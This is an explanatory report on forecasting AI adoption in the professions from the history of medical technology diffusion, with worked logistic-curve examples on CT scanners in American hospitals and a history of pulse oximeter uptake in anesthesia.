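# Forecasting how AI will spread through the professions from the history of medical technology

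## How new tools spread through a profession, and how their spread is forecast

Economists and sociologists use the word "diffusion" for the spread of a new tool or practice through a group of possible users. Diffusion is usually uneven. In the decades after 1950, large American hospitals took up new equipment earlier than small ones, and doctors eagerly took up some treatments that they later dropped. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now entering medicine, law and software development, where it reads scans, drafts doctors' notes and writes code. What can a forecaster of AI learn from the uneven spread of earlier tools among professionals?

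Skinner and Staiger (2015) found that patient survival improved three times as much at American hospitals that sped up their adoption of new technology as at hospitals that slowed down.

### Adoption, depth, niche, ceiling, stall

*Adoption* is a person's or organisation's first acquisition or first regular use of a tool. A shop adopts the card reader when it gets its first one and starts taking card payments. *Depth of use* is how much of the relevant work an adopter does with the tool, which for the shop is the share of sales that go through the reader. A shop that keeps its reader in a drawer for the occasional tourist has adopted it but barely uses it.

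A *niche* is a group of users with the same task, setting, payer and decision-maker. For card readers, hairdressers who work alone are one niche, because each takes a few payments a day, pays the card fees and decides alone whether to get a reader. The branches of a supermarket chain are another, because a head office decides and the chain pays. The *diffusion curve* plots the share of possible adopters who have adopted against time, and the *ceiling* is the level at which it flattens. The ceiling may be far below 100 percent because some possible adopters, such as a kiosk that sells newspapers for small change, might lose money on the fees. A *stall* occurs when adoption or depth of use flattens well below the number who could benefit. If half the hairdressers would gain from a card reader but never get one because the bank's paperwork takes a whole afternoon, card readers have stalled among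 hairdressers.

A stall in adoption and a ceiling that reflects real limits both appear on a chart as a line that flattens. Telling them apart requires knowing who would gain from the tool.

Telemedicine, the practice of medicine at a distance, shows both how adoption can stall and how a tool can be adopted but little used. *Adoption of telemedicine* (Zanaboni and Wootton, 2012) found only one application in full use, the remote reading of X-rays and scans, which two-thirds of American radiology practices reported using by 2003. The other applications had stayed at the early stage for years. Malaysia spent 5.5 million US dollars on a national telemedicine system, but its health professionals handled only a few hundred cases on it before the project went back for re-planning, so a count of installed equipment would have wrongly suggested success.

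The definition of a niche should include who decides whether to adopt a tool, because this can affect how long adoption takes. Fineberg's *Effects of Clinical Evaluation on the Diffusion of Medical Technology* describes a study of three new practices in anesthesia. Anesthetists could adopt two of them on their own. The third, a system for removing waste anesthetic gas from the operating room, needed the hospital's agreement, and the delay between hearing of it and adopting it was several years longer.

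### The S-curve and its formula

Diffusion curves often look like a stretched letter S. Few people have the tool at first, so few colleagues can watch it work, and growth is slow. Growth speeds up as users multiply and others copy them, then slows again once most of those who want the tool have it. The logistic function is the usual way to write this down:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

A(t) is the share of possible adopters who have adopted by time t, and K is the ceiling on that share. The growth rate r sets how steeply the curve climbs, and the midpoint t0 is the date when adoption reaches half of K. The constant e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

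The formula assumes that at any moment adoption rises at the rate r × A × (1 − A/K), so new adoptions depend on how many people already have the tool and how much room remains below the ceiling. Growth is almost exponential while A is small, because the bracket is close to 1, and slows as A approaches K and the bracket shrinks towards zero. The growth rate r determines how long a tool takes to climb from 12 to 88 percent of its ceiling, which is about four years when r is 1 per year and eight when r is 0.5. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, used this interpretation of r to compare farming regions.

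Some algebra turns the S into a straight line. Dividing K by A and subtracting 1 gives (K − A)/A = e^(−r(t − t0)). Turn both sides upside down, take the natural logarithm, and the result is

ln(A / (K − A)) = r(t − t0)

With yearly counts, a forecaster can plot the left-hand side against time and fit a straight line. The slope is r, and the line crosses zero at t0. This works with the yearly counts of CT scanners in American hospitals from 1973 to 1980. But the left-hand side includes K, so the forecaster must assume or estimate the ceiling before plotting anything.

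The economist Zvi Griliches faced this problem with hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that American farmers adopted from the 1930s. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), he tried different values of the ceiling K on special graph paper until the points fell roughly on a straight line, then fitted the curve only to the points between 5 and 95 percent of that ceiling. This worked well because he had data for nearly the whole of each curve. In Iowa, the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed rose from 6 percent in 1935 to 90 percent in 1940. He treated the fitted curve only as a summary of the data, like a somewhat more sophisticated average.

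### Why early counts do not reveal the ceiling

A forecaster has data only from the bottom of the S-curve. Suppose, in an invented example, that surveys find 2, 5 and 11 percent of a profession have a tool in years zero, two and four. The table shows two logistic curves through the first and last of those points, one with a ceiling of 30 percent and the other with a ceiling of 100 percent.

| Year | Survey | Curve with ceiling 30% | Curve with ceiling 100% |
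|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 5% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 11% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| 6 | – | 18.7% | 23.3% |
| 8 | – | 24.7% | 42.8% |
| 10 | – | 27.9% | 64.8% |

An ordinary survey could not distinguish 5.1 percent adoption from 4.8 percent, yet by year ten one curve has nearly stopped at 28 percent, while the other has reached 65 percent and is still climbing.

In general, early data from an S-shaped curve reveal a lot about its growth rate but almost nothing about its ceiling or midpoint, as *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows. The paper constructs a family of curves that grow exponentially up to half their ceiling and only then begin to slow. While they are all still growing exponentially, curves with quite different ceilings coincide, so even unlimited perfect measurements from that phase could not tell them apart. Assuming that the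 true curve is logistic makes the ceiling estimable in principle, but the estimate is poor. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) tests this on logistic growth and finds that data from the early and middle periods alone leave an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings.

Forecasts for professional tools have a further problem, which more early data does not fix. The usual classification of users, which goes back to the sociologist Everett Rogers, divides them into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. Early counts come entirely from the first two groups. Sandberg and colleagues point out that if the later groups take up tools differently, these counts give no information about where the curve will bend or stop. For example, a curve based on large teaching hospitals may not apply to rural ones.

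Forecasters have often made this mistake. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert used a bell-shaped curve, the yearly counterpart of an S-curve, to predict that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Production kept rising, and a growing number of papers announced an imminent peak. Fitted curves also tend to level off too soon. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) reports that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the procedure allows, and recommends preferring the fit with the highest ceiling. This corrects for the software's bias, but a forecaster who favours high ceilings will miss a real stall.

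When the ceiling on a tool's spread is uncertain, a forecaster can draw several curves. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology*, a 2018 research agenda, gives four projections of the number of accelerators up to 2050, each with its own assumed ceiling. Where the evidence allows, it is better to work out the ceiling from who would gain. Griliches found that by 1959 hybrid seed covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt but had levelled off at about 30 to 60 percent in the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where yields were low and erratic and the seed was not profitable on the poorer land. He could explain much of the difference between regions with two figures, the extra yield per acre and the acres of corn per farm. Any attempt to forecast AI niche by niche relies on the same reasoning.

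Parts of Iowa reached 10 percent hybrid seed corn in 1936, while parts of Alabama got there only after 1948. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s, so the later date does not show that Southern farmers were slower to accept a new seed. Almost no farmers planted all their corn with hybrid seed the first time they tried it, so even where adoption was fast, full use came later.

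### Russell's five hospital technologies

The economist Louise Russell tested whether the S-curve holds in hospitals, where professionals answer to patients and insurers as well as to prices. She used data from 1953 to 1974 on five technologies that spread widely through American hospitals after 1950: the postoperative recovery room, the intensive care unit, the respiratory therapy department, facilities for diagnosis with radioactive tracers, and the electroencephalograph, which records the electrical activity of the brain. In *The diffusion of hospital technologies*, Russell (1977) found that the logistic curve fitted these five as well as it fitted innovations in other industries, and that they spread at speeds within the range found in those industries.

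Some technologies spread faster than others. Larger hospitals started earlier and moved faster once they had started, according to Zanaboni and Wootton's summary of Russell's findings. Money also affected the pace. Technologies that were not yet widespread in the mid-1960s spread faster when Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and for poorer Americans, began. Russell (1979), in *Regulating the Diffusion of Hospital Technologies*, adds that this increase occurred in smaller hospitals, which were "always the last to adopt". She also found that hospitals in the cities with the most federal research money adopted tracer diagnosis more than a year sooner than hospitals in cities with none.

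This is good evidence that the S-shape and the head start of large hospitals are regular features of medicine, but it is weaker evidence for forecasting than it looks. Russell picked technologies that had already spread widely, so her sample has no failures, and fitting a logistic curve to a finished success does not show that anyone could have drawn that curve in 1955. The logistic curve also never falls, although doctors sometimes abandon a practice they have adopted. Fineberg's examples include gastric freezing, an ulcer treatment that doctors took up because it agreed with the theory of the day and later dropped.

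### When need is desperate

Kenneth Warner described an exception to the slow start in his work on the arrival of chemotherapy for leukemia, which includes *Treatment Decision-Making in Catastrophic Illness* (1977). In what he named the desperation-reaction pattern, doctors facing a deadly illness without a good treatment take up a new one almost at once, before anyone has shown that it works. A doctor with a dying patient and nothing else to offer sees little risk in trying it, and the patient would die while waiting for a trial. The adoption curve lacks the slow first part of the S and climbs steeply from the beginning, a shape that Fineberg reports for several new drugs.

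In the 1990s American hospitals gave many women with breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant. Insurers at first refused to pay because the procedure was experimental. Then, according to an interview published by CancerNetwork, newspapers ran stories about desperate women whom insurers had turned down, and lawsuits and government mandates to pay followed. Hospitals competed for patients with cut-price offers. Researchers had expected to enrol about 1,000 women in two trials within three years, but it took seven. By 2004 a systematic review had found no convincing evidence that the treatment was better than ordinary chemotherapy, according to Testing Treatments' *Bone marrow transplantation*. The evidence came late partly because the treatment spread so fast, since even the academic centres recruiting for trials were selling it.

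Fast early adoption can mean that a tool is plainly better or that its users are desperate, and a forecaster cannot tell which from the adoption curve alone.

### What human review adds to the forecast

A diffusion curve counts a tool's users but doesn't show what they do with its output. This hardly mattered for recovery rooms, but an AI system produces drafts or judgements that people may check carefully, glance at or accept unchecked. *Human review* means that a qualified person checks AI output before it takes effect. Review uses up some of the time the tool saves, so strict review limits how deeply a profession uses AI, and possibly the curve's ceiling as well. If review becomes less thorough, AI can spread further into the work, but more of its errors get through. Any forecast of how deeply a profession will use AI therefore includes an assumption about review, even if unstated.

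The *catch rate* is the share of AI errors that human review finds and corrects. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the lack of an alert from it, over one's own judgement or other evidence. *Deskilling* is losing the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a tool.

Some invented numbers show how these work together. An AI system drafts 1,000 reports a month, and 40 contain an error. Reviewers who catch 90 percent of the errors let 4 through. If the hospital doubles the number of drafts and the catch rate holds, 8 get through. But if the busier reviewers start to trust the drafts and the catch rate falls to 70 percent, 24 get through, six times as many as before the doubling. Automation bias can lower the catch rate within weeks. Deskilling would lower it more slowly, as reviewers lose the ability to spot errors.

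### Why the histories come from medicine

Medicine has left better records of the tools it adopted than law or programming has. Hospitals answered questionnaires from the American Hospital Association year after year, and Russell built her analysis on them. Insurers kept records of the bills they paid. In *Nation-scale adoption of new medicines by doctors*, Dunn, Braithwaite and colleagues (2012) modelled the uptake of 103 drugs in Australia from 803 million prescriptions. Researchers have also tested many medical tools in trials and later checked whether doctors changed their practice, so a historian can often compare the date of the evidence with the date of the uptake.

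The records have gaps. Fineberg warns that manufacturers' sales figures show where equipment went but not how much people used it, so they measure adoption far better than depth of use. The hospital questionnaires missed some intensive care beds.

A harder problem in applying these histories to law or software is the difference in who pays. In 1977 insurers and public programmes supplied 94 percent of American hospitals' revenue. Russell argued that because patients and doctors faced almost no cost, hospitals bought any technology with a benefit greater than zero, and so adopted technologies sooner and more widely than they would have with their own money. A lawyer working alone who pays for an AI subscription has no insurer or public programme to cover the cost.

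## CT scanners in American hospitals, 1973 to 1980

A computed tomography (CT) scanner combines X-rays with a computer to make a picture of a thin slice through the body. On an ordinary X-ray film, organs overlap, the skull obscures the brain, and soft tissues of similar density look much the same. In a CT scan, an X-ray tube and a detector move around the patient in small steps, and at each step the detector measures how much of the beam has passed through. The computer uses 30,000 to 300,000 of these readings to calculate the density of the tissue at each point in the slice.

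Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, built the first CT scanner in 1967. The British health department supported a version that could examine patients, which a London hospital began using in the early 1970s. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota installed the first commercial scanner in the United States in June 1973. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress, then tracked where American scanners were installed and published its findings in *Policy Implications of the Computed Tomography (CT) Scanner* (1978) and an update under the same title (1981).

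CT partly replaced two unpleasant tests. In pneumoencephalography, doctors injected air into the spinal canal and took X-rays once it had risen into the cavities of the brain. Patients spent 4 to 10 days in hospital and occasionally died. In cerebral arteriography, doctors injected a contrast liquid and X-rayed the blood vessels in the skull, and patients spent 2 to 4 days in hospital. A CT scan could be done on an outpatient and was at least as accurate for most brain lesions. At several hospitals that bought a scanner, use of pneumoencephalography fell by 20 to 75 percent, and most of them reported 15 to 34 percent fewer arteriograms.

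CT was a substitute for older tests, but doctors also ordered scans for many patients whom they would never have sent for those tests, including some with nothing but a headache. OTA estimated that Americans had between 855,000 and 987,000 CT examinations in 1976, while arteriograms numbered at most 350,000 a year and air tests at most 50,000.

### The growth curve

The Office of Technology Assessment counted 45 working scanners at the end of 1974 and 475 at the end of 1976. Hospitals and doctors installed about 40 a month in 1977, about 20 a month in 1978, and about 17 a month in 1979 and early 1980. By May 1980 the country had 1,471 scanners. About 480 were installed in the peak year, whereas the number of intensive care units had never grown by much more than 200 a year.

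The early counts understate demand. In 1975 buyers ordered twice as many scanners as manufacturers shipped, and EMI ended 1976 with more than 250 unfilled orders. The rate of growth up to 1976 therefore depended partly on how fast manufacturers could build scanners.

Orders for scanners fell before installations did. One market survey projected about 200 new orders for 1977, down from more than 400 in 1976, but installations in 1977 ran at their highest rate yet because manufacturers were still filling earlier orders. Someone tracking orders could have seen the slowdown coming while the number of working scanners was still growing rapidly.

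The manufacturers did not see the fall in demand in time. EMI and its main competitor prepared to increase production, and at least six more companies planned to enter the market. EMI's medical electronics division made a profit of $29.1 million in the 1977 financial year and lost $28.7 million the year after. By 1980 eight manufacturers had sold their scanner businesses, stopped making scanners or tried to leave the market.

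### The size of the hospital

Large hospitals bought CT scanners first, as they had with the technologies Russell studied. The table gives OTA's figures for community hospitals, meaning nonfederal short-term general hospitals.

| Beds | Community hospitals | With a scanner, May 1977 | With a scanner, May 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 2,833 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 100–199 | 1,401 | 0.7% | 9.2% |
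| 200–299 | 713 | 6.5% | 30.6% |
| 300–399 | 380 | 14.0% | 57.9% |
| 400–499 | 243 | 25.2% | 70.0% |
| 500 or more | 311 | 44.0% | 84.9% |
| All | 5,881 | 5.1% | 17.3% |

The 1977 shares are too low because OTA's list for that year missed about a third of the scanners that other surveys found. The groups rank in the same order in both years. The overall figure for 1980, 17.3 percent, describes none of them well, because nearly all of the largest hospitals had a scanner by then but hardly any of the smallest had one, and the smallest made up almost half the total.

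The number of patients explains much of the gradient. OTA estimated that running a scanner in the mid-1970s cost $259,000 to $379,000 a year, and that the average fee for a head examination was about $250. In the middle of that cost range, a hospital needed about 1,300 examinations a year, or 25 a week, to break even. The average scanner did about 3,000 in 1976, and estimates of its annual profit ranged from $51,000 to $291,000. A hospital with 80 beds and no neurosurgeon would have struggled to find 25 patients a week.

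Small hospitals could share a scanner instead of buying one. OTA listed 18 mobile scanners in May 1980, and one company reported serving 44 hospitals in southern California from vehicles. Those 44 hospitals had adopted CT, but the table omits any that did not own a scanner. Some small hospitals bought their own scanners. Half of the for-profit hospitals with a scanner had fewer than 200 beds, compared with about one in seven of all community hospitals with a scanner, although for-profit hospitals also tend to be smaller.

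### Large hospitals that went without

Some of the biggest hospitals in the country had no scanner in 1980. Only 17 of the Veterans Administration's 171 hospitals had one. Of those without, 44 had at least 500 beds, and these 44 averaged over 800 beds. The armed forces had scanners in 8 of their 135 hospitals.

Big-city public hospitals also lagged. Local governments ran 47 community hospitals with 500 or more beds, and 32 of them (68 percent) had a scanner, compared with 85 percent of all community hospitals that size. New York City had six without one, including Harlem Hospital Center and Bellevue, which had 1,258 beds and money for a scanner in its budget. Cook County Hospital in Chicago, with 1,326 beds, had no scanner either.

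These city hospitals had patients who needed scans. OTA reasoned that any general hospital with 500 beds almost certainly had a busy emergency room and a neurosurgery service, for which a scanner was close to essential. It also cited modest evidence that scanners changed diagnosis and treatment more at a public university hospital than at a comparable private one. Money was the more likely obstacle. A private hospital could borrow for a scanner and recover the cost from its patients' insurers. A city hospital with mostly poor patients was less likely to be able to do this, and a veterans' hospital had to wait for a federal budget, even though the Veterans Administration could get a lower price. When it asked for competing bids, it paid $375,000 each for body scanners that usually sold for $475,000.

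In a forecast, Bellevue therefore belongs in a different niche from a private hospital of its size, because it has a different payer and decision-maker. Adoption also stalled at hospitals like Bellevue, which had too few scanners even though they had the patients to use them.

The comparison between countries also suggests that the spread of scanners depended on who paid. In early 1979 the United States had 5.7 scanners per million people, Japan 4.6, West Germany 2.6, Canada and Sweden 1.7, Britain 1.0 and France 0.6 (OTA took each country's figure from a slightly different month). A British company had made more than half of the scanners in use in the United States in May 1977, but Britain had only 57 scanners of any make in January 1979. British hospitals worked within a fixed public budget, and France's government authorised scanners in batches.

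OTA pointed out that nobody knew the right number of scanners for a country, so the American figure was not necessarily the correct one, and the lower British figure does not show that adoption there had stalled. The United States also had more conventional X-ray equipment than any other country, and more surgeons per person than Britain or Canada, so part of the gap may reflect a general American habit of buying more equipment and providing more care.

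### What hospitals knew when they bought

CT spread before anyone had carried out a well-designed study of its benefits. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, started a trial in 1973, but hospitals bought scanners while the researchers were still collecting data.

OTA reviewed the published evidence in May 1977 and sorted it into five levels, using a scheme that Fineberg and his coworkers had developed for diagnostic tools. The levels cover whether the machine works reliably, gives accurate diagnoses, replaces other tests, changes treatment, and improves patients' health.

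The evidence was good on diagnostic accuracy but thin on the scanner's effects on treatment and health. Most studies of head scanning found accurate diagnoses in 80 to 100 percent of patients, although some checked the scanner only against other imperfect tests. In one study that used autopsies, the scan agreed at least partly with the autopsy in 88 percent of patients and completely in 55 percent. OTA found one general study of the effect on treatment, in which doctors changed their plans for 19 percent of 194 patients after seeing the scan. It found one comparison of the effect on health, which showed no difference in the death rate of head-injury patients before and after a hospital got its scanner.

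The same London hospital did report that surgeons operated on 33 percent of head-injury patients to look for damage before the scanner arrived, and on 2 percent in the following year. The researchers had not checked that the two groups were alike, which weakens the comparison, but only very large differences between them could explain so big a drop.

Body scanning had much less evidence behind it. OTA could find only small early studies, mostly of the abdomen, yet by 1977 most new purchases were body scanners. The 1978 abstract *Computed tomography cost and efficacy implications* described doctors as accepting CT with "unrestrained enthusiasm" although nobody had fully documented how much it added to competing methods, particularly in the abdomen. Buying a body scanner still had some justification, because the machine could also scan heads and hospitals used it mainly for that.

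The scanner was better studied than most devices at the same stage. Radiologists could see the improvement on the screen, and they treated that as sufficient proof. They were right about head scans, but their confidence doesn't show that such judgements are generally reliable. Doctors were also sure of gastric freezing, an ulcer treatment that turned out not to work.

### Payment, permission and saturation

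The diagnostic gain explains why doctors wanted scanners, but not why they bought so many so fast or why purchases then fell by more than half.

Federal payment helped CT scanners spread, but the dates suggest its role was more limited than *Summary and Conclusions*, the closing chapter of OTA's update, claims. The chapter calls the government's commitment to pay for scans "almost open-ended" and credits it with an important part in the rapid spread. Medicare began paying for head scans in September 1976, at first only for those done on EMI machines. By then OTA's first list already included 379 scanners. Medicare did not pay for body scans until August 1978, when body scanners already made up more than half of those in use. Early buyers must have relied on other payers or expected Medicare to follow. Payment also cannot explain the slowdown, because Medicare widened its coverage in 1978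 and 1979 while sales fell.

The two remaining explanations for the slowdown are government rules on purchases and saturation, meaning that most hospitals likely to buy a scanner already had one. A 1972 law let the federal government withhold part of its payments when a hospital in a participating state spent more than $100,000 on equipment against the state's plan. Under a 1974 law, states were to set up certificate-of-need programmes, which require hospitals to get official permission before large purchases. In March 1978 the government's *National Guidelines for Health Planning*, published in the Federal Register, advised planners not to approve another scanner in an area until each existing one was doing more than 2,500 medically necessary procedures a year.

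Manufacturers blamed these rules for their losses. A survey sponsored by their trade association found that 61 percent of 441 installations could not meet the 2,500 standard. But orders had dropped in the first half of 1977, before the standard existed, and planning agencies approved far more requests than they refused. OTA's 1978 study also found that having such rules did not explain why some states had more scanners than others.

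The main evidence that the market was saturated is that more than 80 percent of the largest hospitals had a scanner by 1980. In a market survey from July 1979, only 23 percent of the 2,250 hospitals with over 100 beds and no scanner were considering one. This low share suggests the market was near its limit, but it could also partly reflect the rules, because hospitals that expected a refusal may not have considered buying a scanner.

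The rules may have helped create the boom. OTA thought hospitals might have rushed to order in 1975 because they knew restrictions were coming. If so, the rules brought purchases forward, making the peak higher and the fall steeper without necessarily changing the total number bought. OTA concluded that there was no good evidence on whether, or how much, the rules had affected the spread of scanners. Fineberg points out that several causes can produce an S-shaped curve, so the shape doesn't settle the question either.

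Saturation is enough to explain the slowdown in purchases among hospitals with 500 beds or more, since few of them still lacked a scanner. But the table of hospital sizes shows that only 31 percent of hospitals with 200 to 299 beds had one, so something else must have limited purchases there. Too few patients, the cost of the machine, and the rules could each have held them back.

### Ways around the rules

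The rules requiring permission to buy scanners covered hospitals but exempted doctors' private offices. In May 1980, 278 scanners, or 19 percent of the total, were in offices and clinics. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) thought doctors had probably bought some of these because hospitals faced delays in getting permission. Doctors also bought scanners and placed them inside hospitals. One survey found that they had done this with at least 61 of 637 scanners in June 1977. In 1979 Congress required approval for any scanner used on hospital inpatients, wherever it was located. OTA feared that this would push more scanners into private offices, where the community had less access to them.

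It is uncertain how many scanners the rules moved into offices. Offices had 19 percent of scanners in both May 1977 and 1980, so the tightening of 1978 and 1979 had not visibly raised their share. But the first rules were already in force in 1977, and nobody knows what the share would have been without them.

Manufacturers adapted too, selling four models of head scanner for less than $150,000, the threshold for certificate-of-need review. Between June 1978 and June 1979, Ohio-Nuclear sold 16 of a model priced at about $145,000 and 6 of one priced at $96,500. In April 1979 the government responded by requiring review of any new scanning service, whatever the machine cost, and extended the rules to mobile scanners, whose number had doubled within a year.

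### MRI's slower start

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which makes pictures of the body with a strong magnet and radio waves, reached American hospitals around 1980 and spread more slowly than CT. At the end of 1984, after roughly four years, the country had 151 MRI units at 134 sites, or one for every 1.55 million people. CT had reached about the same density in September 1975, a little over two years after its first installation.

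MRI spread under different conditions from CT. A 1976 law, passed when CT was already on the market, required makers of a new kind of device to show the Food and Drug Administration that it was safe and effective before selling it. In 1983 Medicare also began to pay hospitals a fixed sum per case, so an extra scan for an inpatient no longer brought in extra money. These changes are consistent with the idea that CT spread quickly partly because of loose payment and light regulation. But MRI was also more expensive, and it had to compete with the CT scanners that hospitals already owned, whereas CT had competed with air injections, so the comparison cannot show how much each of these factors mattered.

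### Forecasting 1980 from the end of 1976

Suppose that at the start of 1977 a forecaster has OTA's counts of 45 scanners at the end of 1974 and 475 at the end of 1976, and wants to predict the number in May 1980. Once the forecaster has chosen a ceiling of K scanners, the prediction is easy to calculate from the straight-line form of the logistic curve, ln(A / (K − A)) = r(t − t0), where A is the number of scanners at time t.

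With a ceiling of 1,500, the left-hand side is ln(45/1,455) = −3.48 at the end of 1974 and ln(475/1,025) = −0.77 at the end of 1976. The line rises by 2.71 in two years, so r is about 1.35 per year. By May 1980, three and a third years later, the line reaches about 3.74, so A = 1,500 / (1 + e^(−3.74)), or about 1,465 scanners.

With a ceiling of 5,000, the two values are −4.70 and −2.25, and r is about 1.22 per year. The line reaches about 1.82 by May 1980, which gives about 4,300 scanners.

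Both curves pass exactly through both counts, and a curve with any other ceiling above 475 would too. The table compares the curves with the actual counts. The counts for 1977 and 1978 come from adding OTA's rounded figures for yearly installations.

| Date | Scanners counted | Curve with ceiling 1,500 | Curve with ceiling 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1974 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| End of 1975 | 196 | 160 | 150 |
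| End of 1976 | 475 | 475 | 475 |
| End of 1977 | about 955 | 963 | 1,315 |
| End of 1978 | about 1,225 | 1,311 | 2,741 |
| May 1980 | 1,471 | 1,465 | 4,306 |

By the end of 1977 the two curves were far enough apart to tell which was closer, but by then manufacturers had already expanded.

Adding the count for the end of 1975 would have made the forecast worse. That count lies above both curves, and the only logistic curve through all three counts has a ceiling of about 680 scanners, which the country exceeded in 1977. One likely reason is that early installations depended on factory output as well as demand, so the counts did not follow a logistic curve closely enough to estimate its ceiling.

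Real forecasters did not do much better. In January 1978 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, warned in *Computed Tomography Scanners* that as many as 2,500 scanners might be operating by 1980. That upper figure is close to what a straight line gives. Adding 40 a month for three more years would have brought the total to about 2,400 by the end of 1980. At the pace of early 1980, the real total would have been about 1,600 by then.

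The investment bank Kidder, Peabody came much closer, predicting in 1975 that the country would have 1,425 scanners by the end of 1980. Manufacturers' figures suggest the country reached that number about a year early. The forecast may have been lucky, and OTA did not report how the bank made it.

State planners tried to estimate the ceiling on CT adoption from who would gain, as Griliches did for corn. South-central Pennsylvania's planners took the yearly number of each older test, multiplied it by the share they expected CT to replace (90 percent of radioactive-tracer brain scans, 75 percent of air tests, 20 percent of arteriograms) and adjusted the total for local circumstances. Massachusetts officials applied formulas from 11 sources to their state and got estimates ranging from 5 to 52 scanners. The state had about 31 in May 1980. Griliches could measure the extra yield per acre, but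 the planners had no agreed measure of which patients gained from a scan. Formulas based on replacing old tests also left out the many patients who had never had those tests.

The curve with a ceiling of 1,500 scanners came within six of the actual count for May 1980 but was more than 5,000 too low for mid-2001, when the United States had 6,635 scanners, more than one for each of the 5,881 community hospitals that existed in 1980. The machine had been changing from the start. The first models scanned only the head and took about five minutes per scan. By 1978 some took five seconds, and by May 1980 more than two-thirds of working scanners could image the whole body. Hospitals had also begun to buy second machines, and the 264 largest community hospitals with scanners owned 360 between them.

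## Pulse oximeters in anesthesia and beyond

A pulse oximeter is a small sensor that clips to a finger and estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Anesthesiologists want to track this continuously because a patient under general anesthesia often cannot breathe unaided, and a misplaced breathing tube can cause brain damage or death within minutes. Pulse oximeters went from almost no routine use to nearly every operating room in North America in about five years. By comparison, CT scanners had reached most large hospitals but almost none of the smallest after seven years on the American market.

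### How light measures oxygen

Hemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and oxygen saturation is the percentage of it that is carrying oxygen at a given moment. Hemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more infrared light, and hemoglobin without it absorbs more red light. The pulse oximeter's clip shines infrared light (940 nanometres) and red light (660 nanometres) through the finger, and a detector on the other side measures how much of each gets through.

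Skin, bone and the blood in the veins absorb light too, but they absorb about the same amount from one moment to the next. The arteries swell with each heartbeat, so the light they absorb rises and falls. In 1972 the Japanese engineer Takuo Aoyagi worked out how to use this pulse to separate arterial blood from everything else in the finger. For each colour, the oximeter divides the pulsing part of the signal (AC) by the steady part (DC), and then it divides the red result by the infrared one:

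R = (AC660 / DC660) / (AC940 / DC940)

A higher R means lower oxygen saturation. An R of 1 corresponds to a saturation of about 85 percent, which is dangerously low for most people.

Theory alone cannot turn R into a percentage, because living tissue scatters light. As Moon, Daino and colleagues (2026), in *Pulse Oximetry*, explain, manufacturers therefore lower the oxygen of healthy volunteers, record R, measure the true saturation in samples of arterial blood, and fit a curve to the results:

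SpO2 = a0 + a1R + a2R² + …

SpO2 is the oximeter's estimate, and the constants a0, a1 and a2 vary by device. The screen shows the saturation the volunteers had when their fingers gave the same R. If a patient's finger differs from theirs in a way that changes R, the estimate will be wrong.

### From the ear to the finger

Instruments that estimated blood oxygen through the skin existed by 1942, and in 1951 doctors in Montreal tried one on children having their tonsils out. In 1976 Hewlett-Packard began selling an ear oximeter that used eight wavelengths of light and was very accurate in the laboratory. But its sensor was a block five centimetres square that heated the ear, it responded slowly, and nobody was sure how reliable it was when a patient's circulation faltered. David Steward, who was head of anesthesia at the children's hospital in Toronto at the time, recalls in *Nellcor* (2021)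 that physiologists used the device in their laboratories but it never became a tool for the operating room. He writes that as late as 1982, North American anesthesiologists almost never monitored oxygen saturation routinely.

Early that year William New, an anesthesiologist and electrical engineer who was starting the company Nellcor, brought Steward a prototype that read the pulse. Users did not have to calibrate it, and its sensor was a clip or an adhesive strip. Steward's department tested it on children having heart surgery and found that its readings agreed well with blood samples. The paper did not appear until 1984. Steward later traced the long delay to a single reviewer who seemed to have an interest in a company selling a rival monitor. Nellcor had begun selling its oximeter, the N-100, in 1983.

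Steward says that by the end of 1986 there was an oximeter in nearly every operating room, recovery room and intensive care unit in North America. That date is probably a year or two early. In March 1987, *ASA Adopts Basic Monitoring Standards* (Eichhorn, 1987) quoted a forecast by Ellison Pierce, a former president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, that sales would reach one oximeter per American operating room by the end of 1988. In September 1987, a newsletter for anesthesiologists also printed advice on how to get a reluctant hospital to pay for one.

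A 2006 analysis of closed American malpractice claims by Frederick Cheney and colleagues gives a rough check on the dates. It found that pulse oximeters or capnographs, which measure carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, were in use in 6 percent of claims for 1985 and 70 percent for 1989. Assuming a ceiling of 100 percent, this is a logistic growth rate of about 0.9 a year, enough to go from 12 to 88 percent in four and a half years. But the figures cover only operations that went wrong and led to a claim, so they are not the share of hospitals or anesthesiologists with an oximeter. If the monitors prevented accidents, operations without them would be over-represented among the claims, and true use would have been higher. The figures are therefore better evidence of how quickly use grew than of its level in any one year.

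### Why anesthesiologists wanted it

In *Aoyagi's Legacy in the US* (Cooper, 2021), Jeffrey Cooper, a founder of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, asks how a sceptical profession came to accept the oximeter without a definitive trial. He thinks it did so mainly because the device addressed a worry anesthesiologists already had. Until then they had judged a patient's oxygen largely by skin colour, but skin turns blue only late. The oximeter replaced this guesswork with a single number that it updated within a few heartbeats.

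Cooper also credits the design of the N-100. The number was easy to read and the sensor easy to put on. The machine beeped with each pulse, and the pitch fell as saturation fell, so an anesthesiologist could hear a drop while looking at something else. Fineberg's survey of anesthesiologists had found that they learned about new practices from each other almost as much as from journals, and Cooper suspects that stories of patients saved by an early warning spread between colleagues too.

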